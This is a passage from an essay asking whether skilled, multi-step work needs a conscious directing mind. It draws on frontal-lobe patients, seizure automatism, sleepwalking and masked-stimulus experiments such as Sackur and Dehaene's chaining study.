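Group studies have since found a milder form of the same problem. Shallice and Cipolotti's *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought* reviews one in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, with a stopwatch to help them. The eight patients with damage to area 10, at the very front of the brain, still remembered to press the key but did so late, about every 48 seconds, compared with about every 32 for the others. They had no difficulty with similar tasks that did not involve timing.

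Patients as striking as those of 1991 are rare in the literature. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, searched for work on people with frontal damage who do well in tests and badly in everyday life. They found 28 relevant documents, including only seven case studies, six of them from before 2000. Much of the later writing was opinion that relied on the same few old cases. One was EVR, an accountant who kept an IQ of over 130 after surgeons removed part of both frontal lobes, but who needed hours for simple tasks and could no longer do his job properly. Newstead and colleagues don't deny that such people exist, and a few of them are enough to support the direction claim. But researchers wrote about these patients because the contrast was so sharp, and it may be weaker in most people with similar injuries.

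### Penfield's sister

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on his sister Ruth in Montreal in December 1928. She was 43 and had a tumour behind her forehead. He removed most of her right frontal lobe, and about an eighth of her brain in all, according to The Walrus' *When Canada’s Most Famous Brain Surgeon Almost Killed His Own Sister*. Ruth was awake for most of the operation, and at the end she asked her "little brother" whether he had finished.

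Penfield changed his mind about whether the operation had harmed her mind, according to *Against the Current* (Leblanc, 2019), a history of his views on frontal surgery. In 1930, he reported that she had no immediate mental symptoms and suggested that other parts of the brain had taken over while the tumour grew. Two years later, he wrote that she had not been up to her own standard in running the house and put this down to "a lack of capacity for planned administration". He could easily have missed the problem at first, because she had lost none of her eloquence or good humour (Mind Hacks, *The hardest cut*, 2007), and a visitor who only talked to her would have found nothing wrong.

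Penfield's 1935 paper describes a family supper that Ruth tried to cook by herself. She had all day and the food was in the kitchen, but by the time the meal was due, she had started only some of the dishes and was upset. Once someone helped her, the meal was soon ready and she enjoyed the evening. She seems to have known how to cook, but could no longer organise a whole meal.

It is less clear that losing the right frontal lobe caused this. The tumour had already spread into the other half of her brain, which Leblanc says Penfield left out when he presented the case again. She also had X-ray treatment, the tumour grew back, and she died about two years after the first operation. Penfield's other patients don't show a simple pattern. One man lost much of his left frontal lobe, and his father said that since his original head injury he "never had a job that I didn't get for him". Two others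 had no obvious problems.

In another patient, Penfield removed a scar that extended into both frontal lobes, and the man's memory improved and he became less distractible. Penfield and the psychologist Donald Hebb thought the scar had been disturbing the healthy tissue around it. So the amount of brain removed is a poor guide to how well a patient will plan afterwards. This is a problem for locating planning in the right frontal lobe, but less of a problem for the direction claim, because Ruth could manage the parts of a dinner better than the whole, whatever caused her trouble.

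A modern experiment, *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury*, found something similar in a larger group of patients, who cooked a simulated breakfast on a computer. The patients understood the task and had all cooked before, but as a group they did worse than healthy people on every measure and were less likely to have all the food ready at the same time. On each measure, though, at least two-thirds scored within the healthy range.

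Some of these patients laid several places at the table when they should have been attending to the food, which suggests that they had made a poor plan or lost track of a good one. But in an abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on a version of the six-task test because they broke its rules, not because their strategy was poor. Making a plan and keeping to it may therefore be separate abilities.

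### Knowing a rule and not following it

The neuroscientist John Duncan studied a purer case of failing to keep to a plan, which he called goal neglect. In his 1990s experiments, pairs of letters or numbers flashed side by side on a screen, and people had to read out the letters on one side. Partway through, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. Some patients with frontal damage ignored the sign, even though they could explain what it meant.

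Counting broken rules is a cruder test of the same thing. In *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, people had to say as many words beginning with a given letter as they could. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe made 3.5 errors on average, compared with 1.6 for healthy people, and the difference came from rule breaking rather than repeated words. But people can break a rule because they have forgotten it, so Duncan's patients, who could still state their rules, are better evidence.

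Duncan also found goal neglect in healthy people with low fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This raises doubt about whether the patients who failed the errands had intact intelligence. Standard IQ tests also reward vocabulary and general knowledge, and Duncan argued that some patients with a high IQ have lost a good deal of fluid intelligence. If he is right, the patients may have lost general problem-solving ability rather than a separate director.

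Lower fluid intelligence explains only some of the evidence. According to Shallice and Cipolotti, it fully accounts for frontal patients' trouble with a well-known card-sorting test, but not for their trouble with several other tests. In one of these, patients have to finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense, such as "banana" for "The ship sank very close to the…". So these patients have usually lost something besides fluid intelligence, though the contrast between their intellect and their failure at everyday tasks like shopping is probably less stark than the famous cases suggest.

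Some patients with frontal damage have a problem that looks like the opposite of goal neglect. They act on prompts that serve no goal of theirs, whereas the errands patients failed to act on goals that nothing around them prompted. The French neurologist François Lhermitte found in 1983 that some patients would pick up and use whatever objects he put in front of them, which neurologists call utilisation behaviour. His patients may only have been politely doing what they thought he wanted, but Shallice and colleagues reported a patient in 1989 who used objects when he had been told to do something else. Such a patient may start to deal if a pack of cards is nearby.

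### How routines compete

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a model in the 1980s that accounts for both failures. Making a cup of coffee shows how it works:

1. A person who often makes coffee has learned a set of routines, such as boiling water, adding milk and adding sugar. Each consists of smaller routines, such as picking up a spoon.
2. Each routine has a level of activation. Seeing the kettle raises the activation of boiling water, and starting the larger routine of making coffee raises the activation of all its parts.
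3. Routines that need the same hand or the same object inhibit one another. If adding milk is slightly ahead of adding sugar, it holds sugar back and its lead grows.
4. A routine runs when its activation reaches a threshold. Once it has finished, its activation falls and another can win.
5. When habit would give the wrong result, a supervisory system steps in. Suppose the coffee is for a guest who doesn't take sugar, but the host always does. The sugar bowl is next to the cup and habit favours the spoon. The supervisory system adds activation to handing over the cup, so that this wins instead.

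The supervisory system only biases a competition that would produce some action without it, and never moves the spoon directly. If the host is deep in conversation, the bias may be missing and the guest will get sugar. The surgeon who forgot about the misplaced artery made much the same mistake, with worse results.

In this model, utilisation behaviour occurs when routines compete without supervision. The cards activate the routine for dealing, and the patient deals because nothing inhibits it. The errands patients had the opposite difficulty, because they needed to start a routine that nothing around them was activating, and only the supervisory system could have activated it.

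The model supports only a limited version of the direction claim. In familiar work, the competition settles each step without a director. A director is needed when the work is new, when a strong habit must be resisted, or when it is time to do something that nothing in view prompts. Even this director risks the homunculus regress, because a system that can detect when habit will go wrong seems to need considerable intelligence of its own.

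Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut questioned the lower half of the model in 2004. They trained a neural network, a program made of simple connected units, to make simulated coffee and tea. At each moment, the network received information about the objects it was looking at and holding, along with a trace of its own previous state, and produced the next action. Botvinick and Plaut did not build in a routine for adding sugar or a larger one for making coffee. After training, the network carried out the steps for both drinks in a sensible order. When they added a little random noise to its internal state, it made slips like those of an absent-minded person. With more noise, its actions became disorganised in ways that resembled those of some brain-damaged patients.

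Richard Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 that explicit routines and goals are still necessary. Sugar from a bowl and sugar from a packet are interchangeable because they serve the same goal. They argued that a system that represents the goal can swap one for the other, whereas a network that has learned sequences depends heavily on which sequences it saw in training. Botvinick and Plaut answered that a network can learn which actions are interchangeable without a separate part for each goal.

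I don't think either side has won, but the network matters to the direction claim because it shows that behaviour can look as if it follows a plan when no part of the system holds one. A cook who knows only her four dishes could be like this network. But the network doesn't explain the errands patients, whose routines seem to have been in good order. They could shop, but they couldn't fit shopping into an afternoon unlike any they had had before. Cooper and Shallice have the stronger case there, since a goal is most useful when someone hasn't already learned the sequence of actions.

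### Whether the lost function has one seat

Brain scans give some support to the idea of a single general system. Duncan and Adrian Owen found that hard tasks of many kinds, from telling similar images apart to holding things in memory, activate the same set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. Duncan calls this the multiple-demand network and thinks that it programs the rest of the brain for tasks that can't be done by habit. In 2020, Moataz Assem, Duncan and colleagues mapped the network's core in more detail, as a group of separate but closely connected patches. If the network does what Duncan thinks, it is good evidence for the strong generality claim, because the same network would help with tasks as different as an operation and an election.

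A network spread over several patches could still have parts that do different jobs. Scans are poor at settling this, since a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Damage is more informative, and Shallice and Cipolotti conclude from it that the prefrontal cortex contains many subsystems. Patients with damage in different places fail in different ways:

- Damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes makes people slow to act. In one simple task, these patients took 821 milliseconds to respond, while healthy people took 607 and the other frontal patients between 533 and 643. They seem to lack the drive that gets a task started and keeps it going.
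- Damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe affects checking. When a signal comes after an unpredictable wait, most people respond faster after a long wait, because they notice that it hasn't come yet and get ready. These patients did not speed up.
- Damage lower on the same side makes it harder to find a new approach. Healthy people who have to finish sentences with unrelated words soon learn to pick an object in the room before they hear the sentence. Patients with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe seldom found such a trick, and took more than four times as long as healthy people.
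- Damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe makes it harder to set up a task and switch between tasks.

An architect had an IQ of 125 and still had the basic skills of his profession after surgeons removed a tumour from the right frontal area of his brain, but he could not work effectively. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman, who studied him, thought he could still add detail to an idea but had lost the ability to move from one idea to a different kind of idea. His problem differed from that of the errands patients, who knew what to do next but did not do it.

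The links between frontal regions and specific deficits are less clear than they appear in the list. A second study of waiting times only partly repeated the first, and two patients with *left* frontal damage have also had trouble with the sentence task. Many of the groups were small. Duncan has argued that scans show few repeatable differences between the parts of his network, but the evidence from brain damage only partly fits his view. Among 80 patients, those with more damage to the network had lower fluid intelligence, as he would expect. Among the 44 whose damage was confined to the frontal lobes, the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for damage outside the network.

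Shallice and Cipolotti suggest a compromise, in which the multiple-demand network is a set of specialised subsystems that combine for difficult work. This seems the most plausible reading, and it means that no single part of the brain directs behaviour. It doesn't refute the unity claim, because several parts in constant contact might still act as one source of intent. Shallice and Cipolotti leave open how the subsystems interact, and whether the unity claim holds depends on the answer.

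### A conductor that is also conscious

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposes that one structure combines direction, unity and consciousness. As Closer To Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* explains, he compares the cortex to an orchestra of many small learning systems that work in parallel. Most deal with the body and the world, but one, the conductor, has learned to regulate the others. It directs attention, resolves conflicts between them and keeps a record of what it has attended to. Bach places it in three areas towards the front of the brain, and denies that it is a homunculus because it is a learning system like the others.

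Bach holds that a conscious experience is the most recent memory, in this record, of what the conductor attended to. On this view, someone who is conscious of the smell of burning potatoes is remembering that she attended to it a moment ago. Information that never enters the record cannot affect what a person says or how she thinks about herself. Without a conductor, he says, people would be "sleepwalkers", able to perceive and move in a coordinated way but lacking "central coherence and reflection".

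This is close to the last three steps of the argument for a directing mind, but patients with frontal damage do not fit it well. If one structure both directs a person's actions and makes the person conscious, damage that impairs the directing should also reduce consciousness. Ruth had lost much of the coherence in her actions and could not organise a supper, yet she was talkative, funny and still able to reflect, and she was upset about the state of the kitchen.

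Bach could reply that the conductor covers three areas, so an injury might damage its control of the other players but leave its record intact. That is reasonable, but it weakens the theory's support for the argument. If control and record can fail separately, they are two functions that normally work together, and the argument needs other support for the claim that control depends on the record.

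The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory offers a reason why it might. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Something can attract a person's attention without her being aware of it, but people control their attention better when they are aware of what they are attending to. Graziano explains this by proposing that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control that attention. The same model supplies the information behind statements such as "I am aware of the smell". If so, awareness helps with control, and a person without it would control her attention badly. Damage elsewhere could still impair control in someone who has awareness, so the theory fits patients like Ruth more easily than Bach's does.

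### Conscious people who cannot direct themselves

These patients show that being conscious and having the necessary skills are not enough to direct skilled work. Those given errands were awake, intelligent and able to discuss what they were doing, but still could not get through a list of easy tasks.

A defender of the claim can object that a patient who stays too long on one errand is conscious of that errand but may not be thinking about the others at all. Shallice and Burgess attribute the failures to the intention not coming back, which is what the defender would expect if people must have an intention in mind when it is time to act on it.

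Goal neglect is harder to explain in this way, although being able to state a rule before or after a task doesn't prove that someone had it in mind during the task. The best reply to the defender comes from a much simpler symptom. Some patients with frontal damage grasp a doctor's finger when it strokes their palm, even though the doctor keeps telling them not to. They have just heard the instruction, so they very likely have it in mind when they grasp. But this grasping is a reflex, so it is limited evidence about tasks like cooking a dinner.

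These cases also complicate the idea of access consciousness. Block's definition combines report and the control of action, but Duncan's patients could report the rule and it did not control what they did. Anyone who argues that skilled work needs access consciousness therefore has to specify the kind of access. If access includes control of action, the claim is nearly true by definition, because it reduces to the claim that an intention can direct work only if it can direct work. If access means only that the person can report the intention, Duncan's patients had it and that was not enough.

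Frontal patients are conscious but lack direction, so they can't show whether direction requires consciousness. Answering that question would take cases of people who carry out a long series of steps, and adjust them to what happens along the way, while their awareness is absent or severely reduced.

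## Acting without awareness: seizures, sleepwalking and laboratory tests

Wilder Penfield's sister stayed conscious but could no longer organise a supper. Penfield believed that some of his other patients could perform skilled tasks without being conscious. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he described three people with epilepsy who carried on with what they were doing during a seizure. One, a serious piano student, would hesitate while practising, which his mother recognised as the start of an attack, and then play on with considerable skill. Another had seizures while walking home from work and kept going through busy streets. He found out only because he could not remember part of the route. The third kept driving, and sometimes discovered later that he had gone through red lights.

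Neurologists use the term automatism for complex behaviour that occurs while awareness is absent or severely reduced. Penfield and Perot (1963) reported that a surgeon could set off an attack of automatism by electrically stimulating the area beneath the uncus, a fold on the inner side of the temporal lobe, if the stimulation was strong enough for the abnormal discharge to continue after the current stopped.

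### What survives a seizure

Penfield's own conclusion contains nearly the whole argument for a directing mind. *Neurology and the Soul* (Sacks, 1990) explains that Penfield regarded everything the brain does by itself as automatic, and believed that a separate mind watches and directs it. In his view, a seizure in the wrong place cut the mind off, and the brain carried on with the last program the mind had given it. He thought the resulting automaton could neither make a completely new decision nor form new memories.

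Few neuroscientists now accept a separate mind, but the philosopher John Searle thought the cases were revealing even if there isn't one. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he accepted that the patients were totally unconscious, and argued that they could still carry out routines but that their behaviour lost its usual flexibility and creativity. He concluded that consciousness makes people more flexible, even when doing something they know by heart.

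If the patients really were unconscious, their behavior is evidence against the strong form of the consciousness claim. Someone walking through busy streets has to wait for gaps in the traffic and step around people, whereas a pianist playing a piece follows a fixed sequence. The walk would therefore show that a good deal of adjustment from one step to the next can happen without conscious direction. On Searle's reading, the patients lose the ability to notice that the situation calls for something other than the routine.

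The evidence for that reading is thin, consisting of a mother's description and what patients worked out afterwards. Nobody tested whether the pianist could play an unfamiliar score or how the driver would respond to a closed road. People who are wide awake also go through red lights, and the surgeon who tied off a misplaced artery was conscious when he briefly lost his flexibility.

Ned Block questioned whether the patients were really unconscious. Searle had written elsewhere that if he became unconscious of the road, his car would crash, which is hard to reconcile with a totally unconscious patient driving home. Block suggested that the patients may still have had experiences, and that the seizure had reduced their ability to use information in reasoning and in choosing what to do. If so, their loss of flexibility is evidence about access consciousness and leaves the role of phenomenal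 consciousness open.

### A drive in the night

The most famous case of automatism involves a much longer series of steps. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old who lived near Toronto, got up from the sofa where he had fallen asleep and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house. He killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He had cut the tendons in his hands and did not seem to feel it. Medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

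The verdict doesn't establish scientifically that Parks was asleep, and some people still doubt it. If he was, he found his keys, started a car and followed a route with several turns in his sleep, which is more than most people would expect of a sleeper. But he knew the way well, nobody saw how he drove, and the roads were presumably quiet. He may also have chosen the destination while awake, because he had been planning to visit his in-laws that day to tell them about his gambling debts. If so, the plan continued to guide him while he slept, as Bratman's account allows, and a defender of the argument can reply that a conscious mind had set the goal of visiting them even if none directed the drive.

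In 2009, Michele Terzaghi and colleagues described a patient who had electrodes in his brain because of epilepsy when he had a confused partial awakening of the kind that can lead to sleepwalking. Areas involved in movement were active as if he were awake, while parts of the frontal and parietal lobes were still asleep. If sleepwalkers' brains are generally in this state, that would explain why they can walk and open doors but rarely show good judgement.

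### The gap in memory

In all these cases, people usually infer from a patient's lack of memory that he was unconscious, but someone can have an experience and forget it. By Penfield's own account, his automatons could not form new memories, so the walker would have had a gap in his memory even if he had been aware of every shop he passed.

Seizures can affect memory alone. In 1992, André Palmini, Pierre Gloor and colleagues described patients who behaved normally during some of their seizures and could deal with the people around them, but later remembered none of it. It would be strange to call them unconscious at the time. Holmes and Tucker (2011), in *Consciousness*, make a related distinction. Seizures that spread through the limbic system, which includes structures needed for memory, break the continuity of a person's experience by disrupting ongoing memory. Absence seizures, which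 spread between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, disrupt voluntary control. Penfield's pianist had absence-type seizures and his walker had seizures that began in the temporal lobe, so the two men may have lost different things.

Researchers can question sleepwalkers with less delay. Jacinthe Cataldi, Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain activity during sleepwalking and similar episodes and questioned them straight afterwards. People described an experience in 56% of cases. In another 25%, they said they had been experiencing something but could not recall what. They reported no experience in the remaining 19%, though they may have forgotten one in some of these cases. Brain activity before the episodes with an experience resembled activity that earlier studies had linked to dreaming.

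Parks also remembered a fragment of the night, his mother-in-law's frightened face. So the most dramatic example of skilled behaviour without consciousness may have involved some consciousness. But the new findings don't show that a conscious agent directs the behaviour either. A sleepwalker who dreams that the ceiling is collapsing may run out of the bedroom without hitting the furniture. The dream would explain why he runs, but something he is not aware of would steer him around a chair that isn't in the dream.

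### A theory of what consciousness adds

Experimenters avoid the memory problem by hiding a single piece of information from people who are awake. The usual method is masking, in which a word or digit appears for about a thirtieth of a second between two meaningless patterns, so people say they saw nothing. If the hidden item still affects what they do, they have processed it without awareness. Global workspace theory predicts where such processing should stop.

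Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s. According to *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013), the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and are not conscious by themselves. They form coalitions, which compete until one wins. The winning coalition then broadcasts its content to all the other processes for a tenth or a fifth of a second, and each responds according to its own specialty. Baars and colleagues compare this to a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because nobody can tell in advance who will need to act. The workspace holds only one to four unrelated items at once. For the cook, the smell of burning potatoes would become conscious when it reached the processes that control her hands, her speech and her plans for the gravy.

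Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons. Dehaene (2009) describes in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* how the brain responds to a stimulus in much the same way for about 270 milliseconds, whether or not the person sees it. After that, a seen stimulus sets off a surge of activity across frontal and parietal areas, while the response to an unseen one fades and is almost gone half a second after the stimulus appeared.

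Dehaene suggests that information has to reach the workspace before a person can do any of the following with it:

- Hold it over a delay. The effects of unseen stimuli usually disappear within about half a second.
- Use it in a new combination of mental operations, where the result of one becomes the starting point of the next.
- Begin an intentional action because of it. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they are blind in part of their visual field but can point accurately to objects there. They do so only when an experimenter makes them guess, and never reach for such an object of their own accord.

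Skilled work depends on chaining operations, so the second prediction matters most here. Philip Merikle and colleagues tested something close to it in 1995. They showed people the word GREEN or RED, followed by a string of characters in one of those colours, and asked them to name the string's colour. People are normally faster when the word and colour match. In this experiment the two differed on 75% of trials, so it helped to expect the opposite colour. People who could see the word learned to do this and became faster when the two differed, but when the word was masked, people remained faster when the two matched.

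The workspace is a means of communication, so the theory supports a conscious director less than it seems to. The workspace doesn't set goals or control other processes. Any coalition can win access to it, and the winner changes from moment to moment. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), Dehaene calls it a common error to equate the workspace with the prefrontal cortex, because the workspace's neurons are spread widely over the brain. He also thinks a machine could have a workspace, which is why some researchers look for one in language models. If he is right, a new workflow depends on consciousness for communication, which is a weaker requirement than a conscious director.

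### Add two, then compare with five

*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) tests the prediction most directly. Participants added two to a digit, or subtracted two from it, and then said whether the result was larger or smaller than five. Most people can do this in about a second, but it is structured like a workflow because the second step needs the result of the first.

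Dehaene (2009), in *L’inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the part of the study that used masked digits. The hidden digit was 2, 4, 6 or 8. People had to respond every time, guessing if necessary, and did four tasks:

1. Naming: say which digit it was.
2. Arithmetic: give the result of, for example, adding two.
3. Comparison: say whether the digit was larger or smaller than five.
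4. Chaining: add two and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five.

People did better than chance on each of the first three tasks, although they could not see the digit. On the chained task, they performed at chance. They could do the addition and the comparison separately on an unseen digit, but could not pass the result of one operation to the other.

Some digits can't show whether a person is chaining. If the hidden digit is 8, the person will answer "larger" whether they do the addition first or just compare 8 with five. If it is 4, the correct answer is "larger", because four plus two is six, but someone who skips the addition will say "smaller". Dehaene therefore singles out in his slides the trials on which the digit and the result fall on opposite sides of five.

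Sackur and Dehaene also ran experiments with visible digits, and they describe conscious chaining as slow, effortful and imperfect. The second operation starts before the first has finished, and at first it works on the wrong number. Someone who sees a 4 begins to compare the 4 with five before they have calculated the 6. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, found that people take longer to do two tasks in a row when the second depends on the first.

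The result is compatible with the case of Penfield's pianist. A piano piece is a long chain, but he had practised it, and according to the theory, only *new* combinations need the workspace. Similarly, in the laboratory, a hidden cue can slightly influence which of two tasks a person prepares to do, but *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* notes that this happens only after hundreds of trials with a visible cue. Perhaps people need consciousness to assemble a workflow, but much less to run one they have already practised.

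A sceptic can object that the hidden digit was too weak. Suppose people get each of two yes-or-no steps right 60% of the time. The final answer is right when both steps are right or when two errors cancel, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. It would take several thousand trials to distinguish this from guessing, so unconscious chaining might occur but be almost impossible to detect.

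De Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) partly answer this objection in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*. They showed 16 people five arrows in a row and asked which way most of them pointed. The arrows were the same in every trial, but one kind of mask left them easy to see and another made them very hard to see. In a separate test, the obscured arrows affected how fast people responded to a later arrow as strongly as the visible ones did (55 milliseconds versus 50).

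People judged the direction correctly 81% of the time with visible arrows and 60% with obscured ones. With obscured arrows, they did better the more arrows agreed, reaching 73% when all five did, so they were adding up evidence they could hardly see. But the last obscured arrow counted the same whatever had come before, while the last visible arrow counted for less if the earlier ones had already settled the answer. So people adjusted to earlier evidence, as a skilled workflow requires, only when they could see the arrows well. The obscured arrows weren't completely invisible, however, since people could pick the right one out of six options 31% of the time, when guessing would give 17%.

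In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) replaced digits with something closer to everyday decisions. Forty people read short stories and gave advice, but the word they needed was masked. The decisions had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, people advised whether a friend should hire Edward, and the masked word described him as clever or stupid. At the next, they first read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the masked word gave John's profession as physicist or accountant. At the hardest, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so people also had to infer that a physicist would have one. They were right 58%, 54% and 52% of the time, respectively. The first two results were better than chance, while the third was inconclusive but slightly favoured guessing.

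This looks like the decline that the workspace theory predicts, but Remiszewski and colleagues interpret it cautiously. The data don't show a clear difference between the second and third levels, and the simplest decisions used different stories from the others. The second level may also be easier than it looks, because somebody who has just read "physicist" might respond to a hidden "physicist" as familiar without combining it with anything. Perhaps most strikingly, people were right 94% of the time when the word was visible, but even the simplest hidden information helped them very little.

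### Claims for a cleverer unconscious

Other psychologists have reported that unconscious processes can do much more. If they are right, the limit shown by the chaining result is specific to masked digits.

*Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, published by Asael Sklar and colleagues in 2012, posed the most direct challenge. They showed an equation to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the equation out of awareness for up to two seconds, much longer than masking can. They reported that an unseen sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" made people quicker to read out its answer, 2. Solving this takes two subtractions, the second starting from the result of the first, which is what Sackur and Dehaene's participants could not do.

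The finding has not held up well. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found generally weak evidence for the effect. Sklar and colleagues had reported it for subtraction but not addition, and the data did not support a difference between the two. Another team had failed to replicate the original results. David Shanks criticised the common practice in this field of testing whether participants could see the hidden items and excluding those who could. Because the tests are noisy, some of the remaining participants were partly aware of the items but scored low by chance, and a small effect in the group may come from them.

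*Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) still defends the view that people can combine two numbers they haven't seen. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) tested whether earlier experiments found no effect because unseen information speeds some people up and slows others down, so that the effects cancel out in the average. As its title indicates, it found that this does not explain the null results.

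A second challenge comes from memory research. David Soto and colleagues reported in 2011 that people could remember the tilt of a faint, masked pattern for several seconds, even on trials when they said they had not seen it. If so, people can retain unseen information over a delay after all. Critics replied that people might have guessed the tilt at once and consciously remembered the guess. In 2019, Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and colleagues set a harder task, in which people had to remember where a hidden square had appeared and mentally rotate that location. People did better than chance even with squares they hadn't seen, but during the rotation their brain activity showed the signs that usually accompany conscious processing. The researchers concluded that the brain can store something unseen for a few seconds but must make it conscious to work on it.

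A third group of claims is the most relevant to the direction claim because it concerns goals. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues gave people a word puzzle containing words such as "win" and "achieve", and reported that they then did better on other puzzles. The words seemed to have given them a goal without their noticing. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce an effect of this kind. Even if the effect is real, people could see the words and were unaware only of how the words influenced them. That is common in ordinary life and doesn't show that an unconscious system can run a workflow.

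Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought for complicated decisions. People read about four cars with either four or twelve features each, then spent four minutes either thinking about which car to choose or solving anagrams. When the cars had twelve features, the people who had solved anagrams chose better. But as Dehaene points out, everyone had studied the cars consciously first, and nothing stopped people thinking about them during the anagrams. Other researchers compared both groups with people who chose immediately, and their results suggested that deliberating had made choices worse, not that the anagrams had made them better. A large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no advantage for unconscious thought.

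Ben Newell and Shanks reviewed this literature on decision-making in 2014 and thought most of it had the same fault. Researchers infer that a process is unconscious because people can't describe it, but they often ask too late or about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks want tests of awareness to be reliable and sensitive, to come as soon as possible after the behaviour, and to cover the information people used. They argued that studies meeting these standards provide little evidence of unconscious influences on decisions.

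To make sure nobody is even slightly aware of a stimulus, experimenters usually have to make it very brief or faint, and it may then be too weak to have much effect. So although nobody has demonstrated unconscious chaining of new operations, the failures don't show that it is impossible.

These methods also limit what either side could prove, because the participants are awake, understand the task and are trying to do it. According to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Dehaene himself explains masked effects by proposing that people consciously prepare a series of processes, which then operates on the hidden stimulus. So even a clear demonstration of unconscious arithmetic would not show that it can happen without a conscious person first preparing for the task. There may be no conscious person at all during seizures and sleepwalking, but nobody can check whether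 this is true.

### Hot dishes and finger movements

Ezequiel Morsella gives consciousness a narrower role than the workspace theory does. His 2005 paper starts from the conflicts that people do and don't notice. When a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy, the brain has resolved conflicting information from the eyes and ears, and the audience is aware only of the outcome. People's pupils adjust to light without any feeling of deciding how far to open them. But someone carrying a very hot dish to the table feels both the urge to drop it and the urge to hold on, and someone holding their breath underwater feels the urge to breathe. Morsella proposes that people notice these conflicts because they are about what to do with the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. Several systems compete to control these muscles, and in his account consciousness is what allows the systems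 to influence one another before the body acts.

Some evidence that consciousness has a specific function comes from how people adjust after a conflict. When a stimulus has pulled them towards the wrong response, they usually concentrate harder on the next trial. *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* cites an experiment by Wilfried Kunde in which people did this only if they had seen the stimulus that caused the conflict, although a hidden stimulus also interfered with their responses. However, Simon van Gaal and colleagues found that a hidden stop signal slows people very slightly, so an unseen stimulus can at least begin to oppose an action.

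Morsella's theory gives only limited support to the argument for a directing mind. In a version that he and several colleagues published in 2016, consciousness passively presents the competing urges together, and unconscious systems decide between them. Most steps in a workflow also involve no such conflict. A cook who feels torn over the hot dish does not feel torn over which vegetable to peel first. And in Norman and Shallice's model, routines constantly compete for the same hand, but the competition is usually resolved without the person noticing.

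Benjamin Libet's experiments from the early 1980s are the best-known evidence against conscious direction. He asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a dot on a clock face when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of brain activity began about half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Many concluded that decisions are made unconsciously and people become aware of them later. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported a similar experiment using choices between charities. They found the usual build-up when the choice made no difference to which charity received money, but it was absent or much weaker when people were deciding where a real donation of up to $1,000 would go. So Libet's signal may be typical of arbitrary choices, such as when to move a finger.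 A finger movement is also a poor model of a workflow because it has no steps. Libet's participants had consciously agreed beforehand to make the movement, so the experiment tested only their choice of when to make it.

### Access without a verdict on experience

Nearly all of this evidence is about access consciousness. In the laboratory, "unconscious" means that people can't report a stimulus or pick it out in a test. The best-supported conclusion is that people can use information they can't report to carry out a single, prepared operation, but have trouble using it to carry out a new series of operations.

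Experimenters measure separately whether people can report a digit and whether they can chain operations on it, and they could have found one ability without the other, so the conclusion isn't true by definition. Being able to report a rule was not enough for Duncan's patients, but Sackur and Dehaene's result suggests being able to report the information may still be necessary, at least when the series of steps is new.

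Access also comes in degrees. Dehaene's slides include an experiment with GY, a man with damage to his visual cortex who says he can't see in part of his visual field. When asked whether something had appeared there, he was right on 141 of 200 trials. When he could bet on his answers, he bet well only 52% of the time, and he often staked little on correct answers. He could use the information to answer a direct question but hardly at all to judge how far to trust his answer. Critics suggested that he may have just been reluctant to bet on weak evidence. If they are wrong, a person can have enough access to complete one step of a workflow but too little to decide whether to continue.

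It is harder to draw conclusions about experience than about access. People don't act spontaneously on what they see without awareness, but Block argued that this doesn't show that experience makes spontaneous action possible. In such cases, the person seems to lack both experience of the object and free use of information about it (access). Either loss could explain the behaviour, and the loss of access explains it more directly. The same applies to the masked digit. To separate the two, researchers would need to find experiences that people can't report, but they normally learn about experiences from reports. Block calls this problem "the methodological puzzle of consciousness research".

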